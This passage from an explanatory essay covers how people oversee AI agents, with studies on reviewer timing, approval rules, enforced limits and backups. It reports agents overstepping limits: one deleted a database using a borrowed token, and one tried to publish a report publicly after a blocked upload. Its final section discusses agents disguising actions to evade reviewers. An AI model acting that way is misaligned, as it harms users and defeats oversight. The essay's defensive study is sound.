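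A review display could list the agent's assumptions separately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out those assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Reviewing the sequence

Some harm comes from a combination of actions that are each safe alone. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email, which may leak the passwords.

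Waghmare and Sufi's software records whether an agent has read any data. If it has, the software requires approval before any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of 2,158 earlier runs, some of which contained attacks. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible, the rule would have required approval for that action every time. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have required it in 18.

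The extra protection added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 compared with 1,895). However, all 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. Both rules also produced about 1.6 requests per harmless run, which is often enough for people to stop reading them. Because these runs were recordings, nobody knows how the users would have answered.

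Language models can look for less predictable combinations, but they often intervene at the wrong time. For *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) marked the first sign of danger in 1,139 simulated runs and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one example, an agent finds a "critical asset" tag on some files and later tries to delete them in bulk without confirmation. The best of 16 models stopped between the two points and named the right kind of danger in 41 percent of runs. On average, the models stopped before any sign of danger in 47 percent of runs and too late in fewer than 1 percent.

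Many of the early stops were reactions to words such as "transfer" and "knife". A reviewer that reacts to such words can seem vigilant in a test full of them and still miss a dangerous step that looks ordinary. For example, smaller models often missed the danger in an overheating autoclave, a pressurised steriliser, when the log showed rising pressure but contained no mention of an explosion. GPT-4o had the best timing of the 16 models, so current models may do considerably better.

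In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to time its interventions. They marked three points: the first visible sign of danger, the step that breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. The training rewarded the model for asking a question soon after the first sign and for blocking the action when time was running out. Some of the unsafe runs were paired with a safe run that differed only in a detail such as a permission or recipient, so the model could not rely on alarming words.

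Across five tests, the model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 53 percentage points, compared with 46 for the best earlier open-source model. A reviewer that caught 75 percent of unsafe cases and stopped 22 percent of safe ones would have the same 53-point gap, but it would raise far too many false alarms for everyday work.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which concerns military agents, suggests limiting the total irreversibility of an agent's actions instead of judging each one separately. Every action gets an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and when the scores add up to a set limit, a person must authorise the agent to continue. An agent that deleted a thousand records one at a time would reach the limit even if every deletion looked trivial. But the limit would not help when one ordinary-looking action does all the damage.

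### Removing the danger beforehand

An organisation can also remove latent conditions before an agent starts work. If PocketOS's token had allowed changes only to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database, whether or not a reviewer noticed the risk. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers already set limits in advance, as well as watching agents work and checking the results.

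Telling an agent about a limit is different from enforcing it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a one-page file of rules and tempted them to break the rules, for example with a forbidden route to a service. A gate, a simple filter with no language model, stood between the agents and the service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every request. In a set of 45 runs without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7.

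These numbers are too small to show whether the written rules helped. An error in Dhuri's script also meant that, at three of the four boundaries, agents with the rules file never ran without the gate. But the rules did make one agent's work worse. It added a feature that the rules file required and the task did not, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99 to 68 percent.

Companies combine enforced limits with review. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. The software company Gusto restricts what its agents can reach before the classifier considers any action. But these limits take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and people are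 tempted to remove a limit that gets in the way of useful work.

Backups protect against mistakes that nobody foresaw, provided they work and are out of the agent's reach. The automatic backups at DataTalks.Club were not out of reach. The only way to test a backup is to restore from it. The test should preferably take place while other people are still changing the data, because Waghmare and Sufi found that a restoration can erase their work.

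Prevention can do more than a large improvement in review. In the illustration with 10 decisive steps and a catch rate of 34 percent, 6.6 get past the reviewer on average. If narrower permissions and working backups made half of the decisive steps harmless, 3.3 would still cause a disaster. To get the same result from better review alone, the reviewer would have to catch 61 percent of ordinary-looking steps instead of 20 percent.

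### Is one recognisable step enough?

There is a serious objection to all this pessimism about ordinary-looking steps. Disasters usually need several steps, and stopping any necessary one prevents the disaster, so a reviewer needs to recognise only one of them. If there are k necessary steps and the reviewer has an independent chance p of catching each, the chance of preventing the disaster is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

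A reviewer who has a 20 percent chance of catching each of four ordinary-looking steps prevents 59 percent of disasters. If one of the four is conspicuous and the reviewer catches such steps 90 percent of the time, the figure rises to 95 percent.

The objection works well for PocketOS, where the borrowed token and the unrequested deletion gave a reviewer two chances to stop the agent before any harm.

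Action-level review works less well when the recognisable step is outside the reviewer's control. In the ledger case, a reviewer who checked only file deletions would not have seen the technician silence the alert.

The chances may also not be independent, as with Bybit's three signers. A reviewer who mistakes a live database for a test copy will approve every step that would be safe on a test copy. Four checks then give the same 20 percent chance of prevention as one.

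Recognising a dangerous step doesn't always prevent it. At DataTalks.Club, the agent advised against the shared setup, but Grigorev overruled it when the harm was still remote and the warning was easy to dismiss.

Even if the harm in a particular run depended on one step, blocking that step might not have prevented it, because the agent could have found another route. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that attempt, but the incident shows that stopping one action can lead an agent to try a worse one.

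In cases like the leaked passwords in *SafetyDrift*, no single step is recognisable as dangerous without the others. A reviewer who considers each action separately then gives almost no protection, because p in the formula is close to zero.

Checking every step also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a harmless task of 100 actions has about a 33 percent chance of at least one needless block. The objection is a good reason to review more than the final command, but review still needs context and limits set in advance.

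### How agents differ from people

Reviewing agents should be easier in some ways than reviewing people. The NTSB had to infer what the controller at Reagan National was paying attention to, whereas an agent's log can record every command and result. An automated reviewer can read that log before each action, and unlike Anthropic's human testers, it doesn't get worse as a session goes on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it, so people are least prepared for the rare events in which they are needed most.

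But a complete log of an agent's actions does not fully describe the system the agent works on. The ROGUE-AI replications showed that the hazard is often missing from the log, so even a tireless reviewer will not find it there.

Human testers caught few dangerous commands, but human review may still be useful if people see fewer and better-chosen requests. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who does so. Suppose an automated filter selected 1,000 of the 100,000 actions in the earlier illustration for human review, including 5 of the 10 decisive ones. A reviewer would then face one decisive step in 200 requests instead of one in 10,000. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this would help, though 1 in 200 is still rare.

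Agents also work fast and at all hours. Vorwerck reports that one Nuro engineer's agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Another agent, at Anthropic, tried to shut down processes in about two thousand places at once before the classifier stopped it. Someone who checks on such an agent only occasionally could easily miss the whole period in which stopping it would help. However, an agent can usually wait. An air traffic controller cannot pause an airliner to think about a clearance, but a developer can postpone an agent's irreversible action until morning and lose only a few hours.

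The most worrying difference would be an agent deliberately disguising its actions. If it learned what the reviewer sees, it could choose mostly ordinary-looking steps. In the illustration, s would approach 1 and the catch rate would fall toward 20 percent, or lower if the agent kept adapting. Axelsson noted that an attacker can gradually train a system that looks for unusual behaviour to accept an attack as normal, which resembles how Jia Tan gained the XZ project's trust.

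Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice, although METR's catalogue includes a few incidents in which an agent's steps could have fooled a careful user. Anthropic suggests monitoring an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, since an agent that hides its intentions may still break a rule, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intentions in its reasoning. An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action however harmless it looks, but it doesn't stop an action that nobody thought to forbid.
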